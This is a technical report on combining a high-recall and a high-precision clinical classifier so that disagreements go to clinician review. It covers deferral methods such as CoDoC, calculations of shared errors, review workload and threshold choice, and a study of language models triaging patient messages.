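| Agreement rule | A clinician | A calibration set for the thresholds | Two answers and whether they match |
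| Trained combiner | Another model | New patients to fit the combiner, plus a calibration set | One combined score |
| Majority vote | A third model | A calibration set for three thresholds | Three votes |
| Learned deferral | A clinician | Patients with a confirmed diagnosis and a recorded clinician's opinion | A score and the range that leads to review |

Balaji and colleagues tried two trained combiners, logistic regression and a support vector machine, whose only inputs were the scores of a high-precision and a high-recall model. Each patient can be plotted as a point on a chart, with one model's score on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The agreement rule divides this chart with one vertical and one horizontal line. Logistic regression divides it with a single slanted line, so a very high score from one model can outweigh a slightly low score from the other.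 A support vector machine can divide it with a curved line.

Neither combiner beat the best single tree model, the balanced XGBoost, which had an F1 of 0.745. Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.724 and the support vector machine 0.728. Logistic regression found 72 of the 108 septic cases with 19 false alarms, the support vector machine found 84 with 38, and XGBoost found 79 with 25. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and they reflect different trade-offs between misses and false alarms more than differences in overall performance.

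The combiners required no clinician review and used the size of each score, which the agreement rule discards. But they gave a firm answer for every patient, without indicating which answers were doubtful. Logistic regression is fairly transparent because a clinician can read the weight it gives to each model, but the curved boundary of the support vector machine is much harder to explain.

A combiner should also be fitted on scores from patients outside the models' training data. Otherwise it learns from the inflated scores of memorised patients and gives more weight to whichever model memorised better. Balaji and colleagues fitted theirs within the training set and do not describe a step to prevent this, which might partly explain the weak results. A hospital with a good combiner could set two thresholds on its output and send patients who score between them to clinicians, which would restore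 the review queue while using the information in both models.

Muylle, Cornu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Performance by Combining Most Sensitive and Specific Models*, used a third model to resolve disagreements between a sensitive model and a specific one. They wanted to predict which patients on interacting drugs would develop a prolonged QT interval, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. They developed several models on 350 patients and tested them on 110 others, then picked the most sensitive, the most specific and the best overall. They used the majority prediction of the three, so the best overall model affected the result only when the other two disagreed.

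The vote found 33 of the 48 high-risk patients, three more than the best single model, and both produced 22 false alarms. The published accuracy of 69.1% does not fit these counts, which give 73 correct answers out of 110, or 66.4%. The published figure matches the accuracy of the most specific model, so it may be a copying error. The researchers chose the three voting models based on their results on the same 110 patients, so a gain of three patients could easily disappear in a new group.

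The QT data also show that the agreement rule can send most patients to clinicians when one classifier is extreme. The most sensitive model flagged 99 of the 110 patients, including 54 of the 62 at low risk, while the most specific model flagged 26. They must have disagreed about at least 73 patients, or two thirds of the total, and the agreement rule would have required clinicians to judge them all. The majority vote avoided that work, but it let a model with a recall of 62.5% and a specificity of 64.5% decide those cases. A hospital with a pair this unbalanced would do better to move the thresholds.

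### Learning when to defer

CoDoC, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, still refers patients to a clinician but uses data to decide which ones. It works on top of a finished model without changing it. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), CoDoC needs the model's score, a clinician's reading of the image and the true diagnosis for each patient in its tuning data.

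CoDoC uses these facts to estimate how often the model and the clinician are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much recall counts relative to specificity. CoDoC then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician has the advantage and accepts the model's answer elsewhere. The deferred scores typically form a band in the middle. CoDoC therefore resembles one model with two thresholds, but it places the band where clinicians do better than the model, which may not be where the model is most uncertain.

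Small tuning sets make the band hard to place, because many pairs of thresholds can give identical results on the same few patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which leaves a single best band. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing worked better on new patients than a direct search for the best thresholds when there were fewer than 1,000 tuning cases, and that the two methods gave nearly the same results with large tuning sets. Anyone choosing thresholds for the agreement rule on a small calibration set faces the same difficulty and could smooth in the same way.

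In stored data, CoDoC outperformed UK double reading of mammograms. For tuberculosis, the researchers used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half for tuning and half for testing, and paired CoDoC with each of five commercial AI systems. With a radiologist reading the X-rays of one in every three or four patients, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems without a meaningful loss of recall, but it did not help with the other two.

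The researchers then checked whether any rule based on the score could have improved those two systems. They allowed up to ten separate bands and fitted them on the test patients, which inflates the result, and still found almost no gain. The two systems were already much better than the radiologists. Hospitals considering one model with two thresholds could run the same check. If clinicians are no better than the model on the cases in the band, sending them those cases adds work without improving accuracy.

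The CoDoC approach has had mixed results since 2023. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, adapted it to grade scarring of the liver. Their system graded 74% to 92% of cases without a radiologist. On a 0-to-1 measure of how well it ordered patients by stage, it scored 0.92 in the main test group, compared with 0.91 for radiologists and 0.90 for the model alone. It referred 36 of the 192 patients in that group to a radiologist, and the referral helped in 23 of those cases. The main benefit was that radiologists had fewer scans to read, since the gain in accuracy was very small.

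Other methods train a network to decide directly which cases to defer, but these have been less stable. Liu and colleagues had good results with a network that took the scores of their 50 models as input. On fluid around the lungs, it matched the performance of an earlier learned method while deferring 36% of patients instead of 69%. But *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) tested this design on 101,442 eye images, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and the network learned to defer mostly the positive images, whether or not the model would have judged them correctly. Small changes in a cost setting also caused large jumps in the number of deferrals. A simple cut-off on one model's score worked better on ordinary images, although it also became unreliable when the researchers added noise.

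Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested learned deferral on 324 chest X-rays with real radiologists' readings. The classic version, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, had an accuracy of 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. A new version, which could also send a radiologist the image with the AI's suggestion attached, reached 97.5% while deferring 38% of cases. It did equally well when its only input was the name of the condition, so it had apparently learned which kind of reader is better at each condition, which could be written as a short list. The researchers pooled the radiologists into one composite reader, so the result may not hold for individual doctors.

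*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still uses CoDoC, a standard example of the approach, to illustrate how software can divide cases between AI and clinicians. CoDoC's developers call their work theoretical because they tested it only on historical data. The system also requires a clinician's independent opinion on every patient used to tune it. Screening programmes often have these opinions on record because radiologists report each image. Emergency departments seldom record a yes-or-no judgement about sepsis before the test results arrive. A hospital would therefore probably have to collect these opinions before fitting CoDoC for sepsis, but it could start using the agreement rule without them.

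## Calculating coverage, errors and review work

A hospital can calculate the agreement rule's coverage, errors and review work from five numbers (the prevalence, and the recall and specificity of each classifier) and an estimate of how often the classifiers make the same mistake. The formulas come from research on pairs of diagnostic tests, where two tests are "in series" if a patient counts as positive only when both are positive, and "in parallel" if one positive is enough. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists older names for these rules, "believe the negative" and "believe the positive" respectively. Agreed positives are the patients who are positive in series, and agreed negatives are those who are negative in parallel.

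The worked example uses 10,000 invented patients, of whom 500 (5%) have the condition. The high-recall classifier has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 80%, so it flags 475 sick patients and 1,900 healthy ones. The high-precision classifier has a recall of 60% and a specificity of 99%, so it flags 300 sick patients and 95 healthy ones.

### If the errors are independent

The simplest assumption is that the classifiers' errors are independent. Then, both among patients who have the condition and among those who don't, one classifier's answer doesn't help predict the other's, and the probability of each pair of answers is the product of the probabilities of the two individual answers.

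| High-recall classifier | High-precision classifier | 500 patients with the condition | 9,500 patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% (285) | 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2% (19) |
| Positive | Negative | 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% (190) | 0.20 × 0.99 = 19.8% (1,881) |
| Negative | Positive | 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% (15) | 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8% (76) |
| Negative | Negative | 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% (10) | 0.80 × 0.99 = 79.2% (7,524) |

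Both classifiers miss the same 10 patients. Of the 304 patients both classify as positive, 285 are true positives, a precision of 94%. The other two rows, where the classifiers disagree, add up to 2,162 reviews for clinicians.

The table also gives the chance that a patient in the queue is ill. This is 9% (190 of 2,071) for the usual disagreement and 16% (15 of 91) for the opposite one, in which only the high-precision classifier gives a positive. So the opposite disagreement, although rare, deserves a proper review. Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014) calculate this chance in the same way for tuberculosis tests in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*.

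If the high-precision classifier is expensive to run, a hospital could run it only on the 2,375 patients whom the high-recall classifier flags, which avoids three quarters of the runs. But the 91 patients whom only the high-precision classifier flags would then count as negatives, and the number of missed patients would rise from 10 to 25.

Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) note in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* that the literature commonly assumes tests are independent. They say it does so because the assumption simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on each other, but neither reason is evidence that the tests are independent.

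### If the classifiers share errors

Some patients are harder to diagnose than others, whatever the method. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives the example of looking for a parasite in stool under a microscope. A severe infection puts more parasites in the sample, which makes them easier to find. If severity also affects a second test, the two tests will tend to miss the same mild infections.

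A covariance measures this tendency. Among patients with the condition, it is the share that both classifiers label positive minus the share expected if the classifiers were independent. Patients without the condition have a separate covariance. In the table below, R₁ and S₁ are the recall and specificity of the high-recall classifier, R₂ and S₂ are those of the high-precision classifier, and c₁ and c₀ are the covariances among patients with and without the condition.

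| High-recall classifier | High-precision classifier | With the condition | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | H = R₁R₂ + c₁ | F = (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) + c₀ |
| Positive | Negative | R₁(1 − R₂) − c₁ | (1 − S₁)S₂ − c₀ |
| Negative | Positive | (1 − R₁)R₂ − c₁ | S₁(1 − S₂) − c₀ |
| Negative | Negative | M = (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) + c₁ | N = S₁S₂ + c₀ |

H, M, F and N stand for hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which evaluates tests for an intestinal infection in sheep, expresses them in terms of the recall and specificity of series and parallel testing. In series, recall is H and specificity is 1 − F. In parallel, recall is 1 − M and specificity is N.

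A positive covariance raises both M and F. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the same result as lower recall when tests are combined in parallel and lower specificity when they are combined in series. Under the agreement rule, no clinician reviews the resulting missed cases and false positives, because both classifiers agree on them.

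The covariance has an upper limit, because two classifiers cannot both be positive more often than the one that is positive less often. Dendukuri and Joseph give the limits as

c₁ ≤ min(R₁, R₂) − R₁R₂ and c₀ ≤ min(S₁, S₂) − S₁S₂.

In the example, these are 0.60 − 0.57 = 0.03 and 0.80 − 0.792 = 0.008. At both limits, the high-recall classifier also flags every patient that the high-precision classifier flags. This is called the nested case, and it always occurs when the two classifiers are one model with two thresholds.

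With π for the prevalence, the results for the whole system are as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Independent errors | Nested case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | π(H + M) + (1 − π)(F + N) | 78.4% | 80.2% |
| Reviews | 10,000 × (1 − coverage) | 2,162 | 1,980 |
| Precision of agreed positives | πH / [πH + (1 − π)F] | 285/304 = 94% | 300/395 = 76% |
| Patients missed by both | 10,000 × πM | 10 | 25 |
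| False omission rate of agreed negatives | πM / [πM + (1 − π)N] | 0.13% | 0.33% |
| Share of the queue with the condition | π(1 − H − M) / (1 − coverage) | 205/2,162 = 9.5% | 175/1,980 = 8.8% |

In the nested case, the agreed positives are the high-precision classifier's positives, so their precision is 76%, the same as that classifier's alone. The agreed negatives are likewise the high-recall classifier's negatives, so agreement adds no evidence to either answer.

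Higher coverage can therefore be a bad sign. Going from independence to the nested case saves 182 reviews but adds 91 errors that nobody reviews, exactly one for every two reviews saved. The ratio is always the same, because a disagreement contains one wrong answer and a shared error contains two:

shared errors = (errors of one classifier + errors of the other − disagreements) / 2.

With independent errors, the formula gives (1,925 + 295 − 2,162)/2 = 29 shared errors, which matches the 10 missed patients and 19 false alarms. The formula is useful for checking a table of results but poor for estimating shared errors, because it subtracts one large number from another. If the high-recall classifier's specificity were measured as 81% instead of 80%, the estimate would be about −19.

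### How much the covariance matters

In the example, small covariances of 0.03 and 0.008 multiply the missed patients by 2.5 and the shared false alarms by five. Each covariance should be compared with the probability of a shared error under independence, which was only 0.02 for misses and 0.002 for false alarms.

*Sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests interpreted in series or parallel*, a help page for the statistical software package epiR, gives an example in which dependence between two tests is easy to overlook. An antibody test and a genetic test for a salmon disease had recalls of 78.4% and 92.6% on 176 infected animals. Both tests were positive for 134 of the animals (76.1%). The product of the recalls is 72.6%, so the covariance was 0.035. Nine infected animals tested negative on both, compared with about three expected under independence, even though the help page calls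 the covariance small.

Fanshawe and colleagues studied 1,309 patients who had the same stool test for hidden blood twice during investigation for bowel cancer. Among the 1,299 without cancer, 129 were positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have been positive both times, but 63 were. Independent errors would also have meant that at least one of the two tests caught 99% of cancers. Together, the tests caught nine of the ten patients with cancer, no more than the first test alone, although ten cases are too few to estimate recall well. Repeating one test is an extreme form of dependence, but two models that use the same vital signs may make errors that are nearly as dependent.

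To calculate the covariances, a hospital needs to know which patients were really ill. The counts of agreement and disagreement alone are not enough. Dendukuri and Joseph analysed 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada whom doctors had tested for a parasitic worm with a stool examination and a blood test. Both tests were positive in 38 people and negative in 35, and they disagreed about the other 89. These counts are compatible with a perfect stool test and a prevalence of 25%, which would make all 35 shared negatives correct, but also with everyone being infected, which would make all 35 wrong. The second possibility is far-fetched, but only outside knowledge about the tests can exclude it.

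Without labelled patients, a hospital can still calculate limits on the number of errors and reviews. Böttcher and colleagues use inequalities that hold for any form of dependence between the classifiers, including the unusual case in which each tends to be right where the other is wrong. In the example, these inequalities allow 0 to 25 missed patients and 0 to 95 shared false alarms, but only 1,980 to 2,220 reviews. The classifiers' individual accuracies are therefore enough to plan staffing, but give little information about safety.

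A hospital that needs a single planning figure could follow Ling and colleagues, who treat a covariance halfway to its limit as moderate dependence in their simulations. In the example, this gives about 18 missed patients, 57 shared false alarms and a precision of 84% for agreed positives. A cautious hospital would plan with the nested case until it has measured the covariances on its own patients.

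### What the reviewers add

Clinicians can find only the sick patients who reach them. If reviewers recognise a share R₃ of the sick patients in the queue and correctly clear a share S₃ of the healthy ones, then

total recall = H + R₃(1 − H − M) and total specificity = N + S₃(1 − F − N).

With independent errors, total recall is 0.57 + 0.41R₃, which is 98% if reviewers are perfect and 90% if they catch 80% of the positive cases they review. In the nested case, total recall is 0.60 + 0.35R₃, which is 95% with perfect reviewers and 88% with reviewers who catch 80%. Total recall in the nested case cannot exceed the recall of the high-recall classifier.

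The first of these results also follows from Böttcher and colleagues' formula for a majority vote among three independent tests, because the clinician is in effect a third test used only to break ties. But a clinician who looks at the same vital signs as the models will find many of the same patients difficult, so R₃ has to be measured on patients on whom the classifiers disagreed. A doctor's accuracy on ordinary patients will probably overestimate it.

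Reviewers also add false alarms. If they clear 90% of the healthy patients in the nested queue, they wrongly call about 180 people positive, nearly twice the 95 false alarms from cases where the classifiers agree. Total specificity is then 97%.

The hospital could drop the high-precision classifier and have clinicians review all 2,375 patients whom the high-recall classifier flags. With the same reviewers, this would find 380 of the 500 sick patients and produce 190 false positives. The agreement rule in the nested case finds 440 sick patients, produces about 275 false positives and needs 395 fewer reviews. It finds 60 more sick patients because agreed positives skip review, so reviewers can't dismiss them by mistake. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because patients with very high scores tend to be obvious cases that reviewers rarely miss.

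### The effect of prevalence

Suppose the hospital moves the nested pair to a population with a different prevalence, and recall and specificity stay the same.

| Per 10,000 patients, nested case | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agreed positives | 60 of 159 (38%) | 300 of 395 (76%) | 1,200 of 1,280 (94%) |
| Patients missed by both | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| False omission rate | 0.06% | 0.33% | 1.5% |
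| Reviews | 1,916 | 1,980 | 2,220 |
| Patients in the queue with the condition | 35 (2%) | 175 (9%) | 700 (32%) |

At 1% prevalence, most agreed positives are wrong. Clinicians do almost as much work as at 5% because most queued patients are healthy, but they find only a fifth as many cases. A reviewer who sees one sick patient in 55 may come to expect that the next one is healthy, which would lower R₃.

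The high-precision classifier would need a specificity of about 99.8%, while keeping its recall at 60%, to restore a precision of 76% at 1% prevalence. Raising its threshold would improve specificity but lower recall, so a hospital may not be able to get both.

Böttcher and colleagues point out that the main source of error shifts from false positives to missed cases as a disease becomes more common. In the nested example, the two kinds of unreviewed error are equally frequent at a prevalence of about 17%. Below that prevalence, a hospital should worry more about treating healthy people, and above it, more about missed cases among the agreed negatives, unless one kind of error does much more harm than the other.

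Test data with an unrealistically high share of positives make precision look higher than it will be in practice. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024) used language models to choose relevant studies for medical reviews. On a set of 800 records, about a third of them relevant, the highest precision was 93%. On all 119,691 search results, where about one in 440 was relevant, precision was between 0.4% and 9.6%, although recall stayed between 76% and 100%. A hospital whose calibration set contains extra sick patients should take only the recalls, specificities and covariances from it, and use the local prevalence in the formulas.

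### Converting reviews into clinician time

Suppose the 10,000 patients arrive over 100 days and each review takes 10 minutes. Each hospital should replace this assumed review time with its own measurement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, found that studies are inconsistent in addressing whether the alert burden is manageable, so it offers little help with planning.

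| Reviewers catch 80% of cases | Independent, 5% prevalence | Nested, 5% prevalence | Nested, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | 21.6 | 19.8 | 19.2 |
| Clinician hours per day | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Cases found by review per day | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Reviews per case found | 13 | 14 | 68 |
| Clinician hours per case found | 2.2 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Reviews per case found equals 1 divided by the product of R₃ and the share of the queue with the condition. It is the best single measure of whether the review is worth doing. Two and a half hours of a clinician's time to find one case of sepsis may be acceptable, but more than 11 hours would be hard to defend if the clinician could find more cases by examining other patients.

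At the 26.76% disagreement rate that Balaji and colleagues reported, clinicians in this department would do about 27 reviews a day, which would take them about four and a half hours in total.

### Moving the thresholds

In the nested case, the high-recall classifier's threshold alone determines how many patients both classifiers miss, and the high-precision classifier's threshold alone determines how many false alarms they share. Clinicians don't review either kind of error. The number of reviews is the number of patients the high-recall classifier flags minus the number the high-precision classifier flags.

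The table changes one threshold at a time. The recall and specificity at each new setting are invented but could belong to a single model.

| Nested case, 5% prevalence | Missed by both | Shared false alarms | Reviews | Cases found in total (reviewers catch 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 25 | 95 | 1,980 | 440 |
| High-recall threshold lowered (recall 98%, specificity 65%) | 10 | 95 | 3,420 | 452 |
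| High-recall threshold raised (recall 90%, specificity 88%) | 50 | 95 | 1,195 | 420 |
| High-precision threshold raised (recall 50%, specificity 99.8%) | 25 | 19 | 2,106 | 430 |
| High-precision threshold lowered (recall 70%, specificity 97%) | 25 | 285 | 1,740 | 450 |

The review workload depends mainly on the high-recall threshold. Lowering it sends 15 more sick patients to review but requires 1,440 more reviews. Reviewers would recognise 12 of the 15, so each additional case found requires 120 reviews, compared with an average of 14 at the original thresholds. An overall average can make a bad change look acceptable, so a hospital should separately calculate the number of reviews per additional case found.

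Raising the high-precision threshold takes much less review work for each false alarm prevented. It prevents 76 shared false alarms and adds 126 reviews. But it also moves 50 sick patients from the agreed positives into the queue, where reviewers would dismiss 10 of them. Raising the threshold therefore lowers total recall unless reviewers correctly identify all of these patients.

When the errors are not fully nested, each threshold also has a small effect on the other kind of error. For example, if the errors are independent, raising the high-precision threshold to a recall of 50% would increase the number of patients missed by both classifiers from 10 to 12 or 13, because the high-precision classifier would flag fewer of the patients the other one misses.

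### Choosing thresholds for a fixed review capacity

If the department can spare two clinician hours a day, it can do 12 reviews a day, or 1,200 per 10,000 patients. The maximum review rate is therefore 12%, but the original thresholds give a rate of 19.8%.

Keeping those thresholds and leaving the queue unfinished is the worst response. If clinicians reviewed 1,200 of the 1,980 patients in no particular order, they would find about 85 cases, and the system would find 385 in total. Raising the high-recall classifier's threshold until its recall falls to 90% shrinks the queue to 1,195 patients and increases the total to 420 cases. This doubles the number of sick patients both classifiers miss, from 25 to 50, but clinicians can finish the queue instead of leaving about 69 sick patients unreviewed.

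A hospital can find the best pair of thresholds by trying every combination on its calibration set:

1. Count the four pairs of answers separately for patients with and without the condition, and weight the counts to the local prevalence.
2. Discard combinations that exceed the maximum review rate.
3. Discard those whose agreed positives have too low a precision, or whose agreed negatives have too high a false omission rate.
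4. Choose the combination that finds the most cases, using a realistic value for R₃.

Of the settings in the table and their combinations, two need fewer than 1,200 reviews, both with the high-recall classifier set to 90% recall. Pairing it with the original high-precision threshold finds 420 cases, with 76% precision among agreed positives. Pairing it with the lower threshold needs 955 reviews and finds 430 cases, but precision among agreed positives drops to 55%. The choice depends on what an agreed positive leads to. Precision of 55% may be enough for calling a nurse to the bedside, but not for starting a risky treatment.

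If no combination passes the third step, the hospital needs better classifiers or more reviewers.

The maximum rate should also leave room for busy days. If patients arrive independently of each other, a department that averages 12 reviews a day will have more than 12 on nearly half of all days. To exceed 12 on only one day in 20, it has to plan for an average below eight. Sepsis cases also cluster in infection seasons, so the average may need to be lower still.

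### Patients whom the software scores repeatedly

So far each patient has had one pair of answers. Many hospital systems score inpatients again every 15 minutes, so a patient on whom the classifiers disagree for five hours would produce 20 pairs. If each pair created a review task, the workload for that patient would be 20 times the calculated figure. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that 406 patients in a children's intensive care unit triggered 895 sepsis alerts in three months, and 140 patients triggered 925 in the same season a year later.

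Merging repeated disagreements into one task per patient helps, but new patients still join the queue as scores change. In the nested example, the first scoring sends 1,805 healthy patients to review. A second scoring would add none if everyone's scores stayed the same. If the second scores were unrelated to the first, the total number of healthy patients sent to review would rise to 3,267, and the number called positive by both classifiers in at least one scoring would rise from 95 to 189. The number of sick patients missed both times would fall from 25 to about one. Results for real patients lie between these extremes, and sick patients first found at the second scoring start treatment later.

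The recall and specificity in the formulas must therefore refer to the same unit as the result. At thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients per stay, the Epic model had recall of 25% to 44% and precision of only 2% to 4% when Wong and colleagues counted every score and asked whether sepsis began within four hours. Staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts per case, compared with four to eight when any sepsis later in the stay counted as a success. The model and threshold were the same throughout, so the number of reviews per case is hard to interpret without the time window.

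Per-stay figures have another flaw, which Tuttle and colleagues explain. Their per-stay analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Recall and specificity therefore cover different periods, and no clinician makes a decision that combines them. Putting them into the formulas gives a rough per-stay estimate of how many patients to review, but not the number of review tasks on a given shift.

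Staffing also depends on when reviews are needed. In the same study, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours. An average of 20 reviews a day may therefore mean a long queue in the emergency department and almost no reviews on the wards.

The hospital also has to define agreement over time. If the high-recall classifier is positive at 8:00 but returns to negative before the high-precision one becomes positive at 14:00, both were positive during the stay but never at the same time. Requiring both to be positive at the same time will produce fewer agreed positives than counting positives at any time during the stay. The hospital should use the same definition when it sets the thresholds and when the system is running.

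A clinician's decision to clear a patient needs an expiry time. Wong and colleagues found that silencing alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number, but precision stayed low. Silencing can also hide later alerts that matter, as it did in Tuttle and colleagues' simulation. A better rule might be to keep the patient out of the queue only while both classifiers' answers stay the same. If the high-precision classifier also turned positive, the patient would immediately become an agreed positive, whatever the reviewer had decided earlier. No study cited here has tested this rule, but a hospital could simulate it on stored scores before using it to see how many review tasks it would create.

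## Testing whether both classifiers make the same mistakes

The method's main danger is that clinicians never review errors that both classifiers make, because they see only the disagreements. In the worked example of 10,000 patients, both classifiers missed either 10 people or 25, depending only on how much their errors overlapped. A hospital therefore has to measure this overlap on its own patients before it accepts the answers on which the classifiers agree.

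### Where shared errors come from

Two models trained on the same patients have the same gaps. If the training hospital saw few pregnant women, neither model can learn much about sepsis in pregnancy, and both may misread the faster heart rate that is normal in pregnancy. Both models also learn from the same wrong labels. If doctors there often recorded sepsis in frail patients as pneumonia, both models learn to call such patients negative. A test that takes its labels from the same records would then count the shared mistake as correct.

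Missing information can mislead models from different developers in the same way. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems with questions about real hospital records, including some questions that the records could not answer. One patient had cirrhosis, confusion from liver disease and fluid in the abdomen, but the record contained no test of the fluid for infection. The right response was that the necessary data were missing. Thirteen systems gave a definite answer anyway, and 12 of them gave the same one, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Those 12 included models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a hospital could have paired models from any two of these companies and still accepted the wrong answer.

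Some cases are too hard for almost every model. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 language models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. The models averaged 73.5% without reference material, but all 34 got the same two questions wrong. Adding a third or fourth model to a pair would not have exposed those errors.

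Two products from different vendors can also share a base model, because many clinical tools adapt one of a small number of general language models. A hospital should ask each vendor which base model it used, which patients' data it trained on and who labelled the data.

### Counting the shared errors

The test requires local patients whose diagnoses don't depend on either classifier. If only patients with a positive result from at least one classifier had a full work-up, the records would list as healthy the patients whom both classifiers missed, and the test would find no shared misses.

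Staff then separate patients with the condition from those without it, because overall agreement comes mostly from patients who are easy to rule out. High agreement can therefore be misleading. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026), language models selecting papers for literature reviews agreed closely (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) but missed about half of the relevant ones. Only 12% of the papers were relevant, so the models could agree on most papers by rejecting nearly everything.

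Within each group, staff count each classifier's errors and the errors that both make. If the errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be

errors of one classifier × errors of the other / patients in the group.

The table applies this to an invented test set of 2,400 patients. Each classifier has the same recall and specificity as in the worked example.

| | With the condition (400) | Without the condition (2,000) |
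|---|---|---|
| Errors of the high-recall classifier | 20 | 400 |
| Errors of the high-precision classifier | 160 | 20 |
| Shared errors expected under independence | 20 × 160/400 = 8 | 400 × 20/2,000 = 4 |
| Shared errors found | 17 | 15 |
| Largest possible number | 20 | 20 |

The high-recall classifier missed 20 patients, and the high-precision classifier caught only three of them. If their errors were independent, it would have caught 12. These counts give the covariances for the formulas in the previous section. At the same rates, the two classifiers would share 21 misses and 71 false alarms among the 10,000 patients in the worked example, much closer to the nested case (25 and 95) than to independence (10 and 19).

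The test needs many patients with the condition, because a good high-recall classifier misses few of them. A set with 100 such patients would contain only about five misses. If the high-precision classifier also missed four of those five, the overlap could be due to chance, because independent errors would produce an overlap at least that large about one time in eleven. A small test that finds no significant overlap is therefore poor evidence of independence, and the hospital should keep planning for the nested case.

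Counting the shared misses by subgroup shows which patients both classifiers miss most often. Suppose eight of the 17 shared misses came from 50 patients taking drugs that suppress the immune system, and nine from the other 350. Both classifiers would then have missed 16% of the first group and less than 3% of the second, and the hospital could send everyone on those drugs to a clinician regardless of the classifiers' results. The hospital should choose the subgroups in advance, because if it searches through dozens, a few will have high rates by chance. Each hospital needs its own count, because one may measure lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) on arrival and another hours later.

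Clinicians should also read the record behind every shared error. When two models contradict a label, the label itself may be wrong.

### The patient-message triage study

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) simulated the agreement rule on 300 messages from a public collection of online medical consultations. Language models had to choose one of four labels for each message: self-care (correct for 144 messages), a routine appointment (93), urgent review within 24 to 48 hours (37) or emergency care (26).

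The researchers paired four models in five ways. Every model received the same instructions, with either 4 or 12 worked examples. The table's counts of wrong labels are calculated from the published percentages.

| Pair (number of examples) | Sent to review | Agreed labels that were correct | Wrong labels accepted, out of 300 messages | Agreed "self-care" correct | Agreed "urgent" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
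| GPT-4o mini (12), Llama 3.1 8B (12) | 42.7% | 56.4% | 75 | 94.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (12), Llama 3.1 8B (12) | 39.0% | 56.8% | 79 | 97.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (12), Qwen3 8B (4) | 36.0% | 59.9% | 77 | 91.7% | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (12), Qwen3 8B (4) | 35.0% | 53.8% | 90 | 94.2% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (12), Qwen3 8B (12) | 32.0% | 58.8% | 84 | 90.7% | 27.0% |

Labels that both models agreed on were correct 54% to 60% of the time, a little better than each model's accuracy alone, which ranged from 41% to 51%. But even if clinicians had judged every reviewed message perfectly, 25% to 30% of all messages would have had the wrong label.

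In the published comparisons, the pair with the most accurate agreed labels was Llama with 12 examples and Qwen with 4. Both models were wrong about 120 messages. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about fewer than 80. They chose different wrong labels for 43 of the 120, so those messages went to review. These made up about 40% of the 108 messages in the queue, so a reviewer who simply picked the more plausible of the two suggestions would often have been wrong.

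That comparison pools all four labels, so some of the excess may arise because certain kinds of message are hard for any model. Of the 26 emergencies, Llama recognised 11 and Qwen 15, including nine that both recognised. Both therefore missed nine, compared with about six expected if their errors were independent. Neither model rated any emergency more than one level too low, so both must have labelled these nine "urgent". The rule would have accepted a wait of up to 48 hours for each. The same calculation for the first, second and fourth pairs in the table gives seven to nine shared misses, against four to six expected. These excesses are small enough to be due to chance, and the pairs overlap, so they do not count as four separate confirmations.

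When Llama and Qwen both wrongly labelled a message "urgent", it was usually less serious. They agreed on "urgent" for 59 messages, of which 14 were urgent, nine were emergencies and 36 were less serious. The shared instructions probably contributed, because they told every model to choose the higher-risk label when it was unsure between two. Giving the models the same examples may also have contributed to shared mistakes. When Qwen received the same 12 examples as Llama instead of four, the pair agreed on 12 more messages, but seven more errors went unreviewed.

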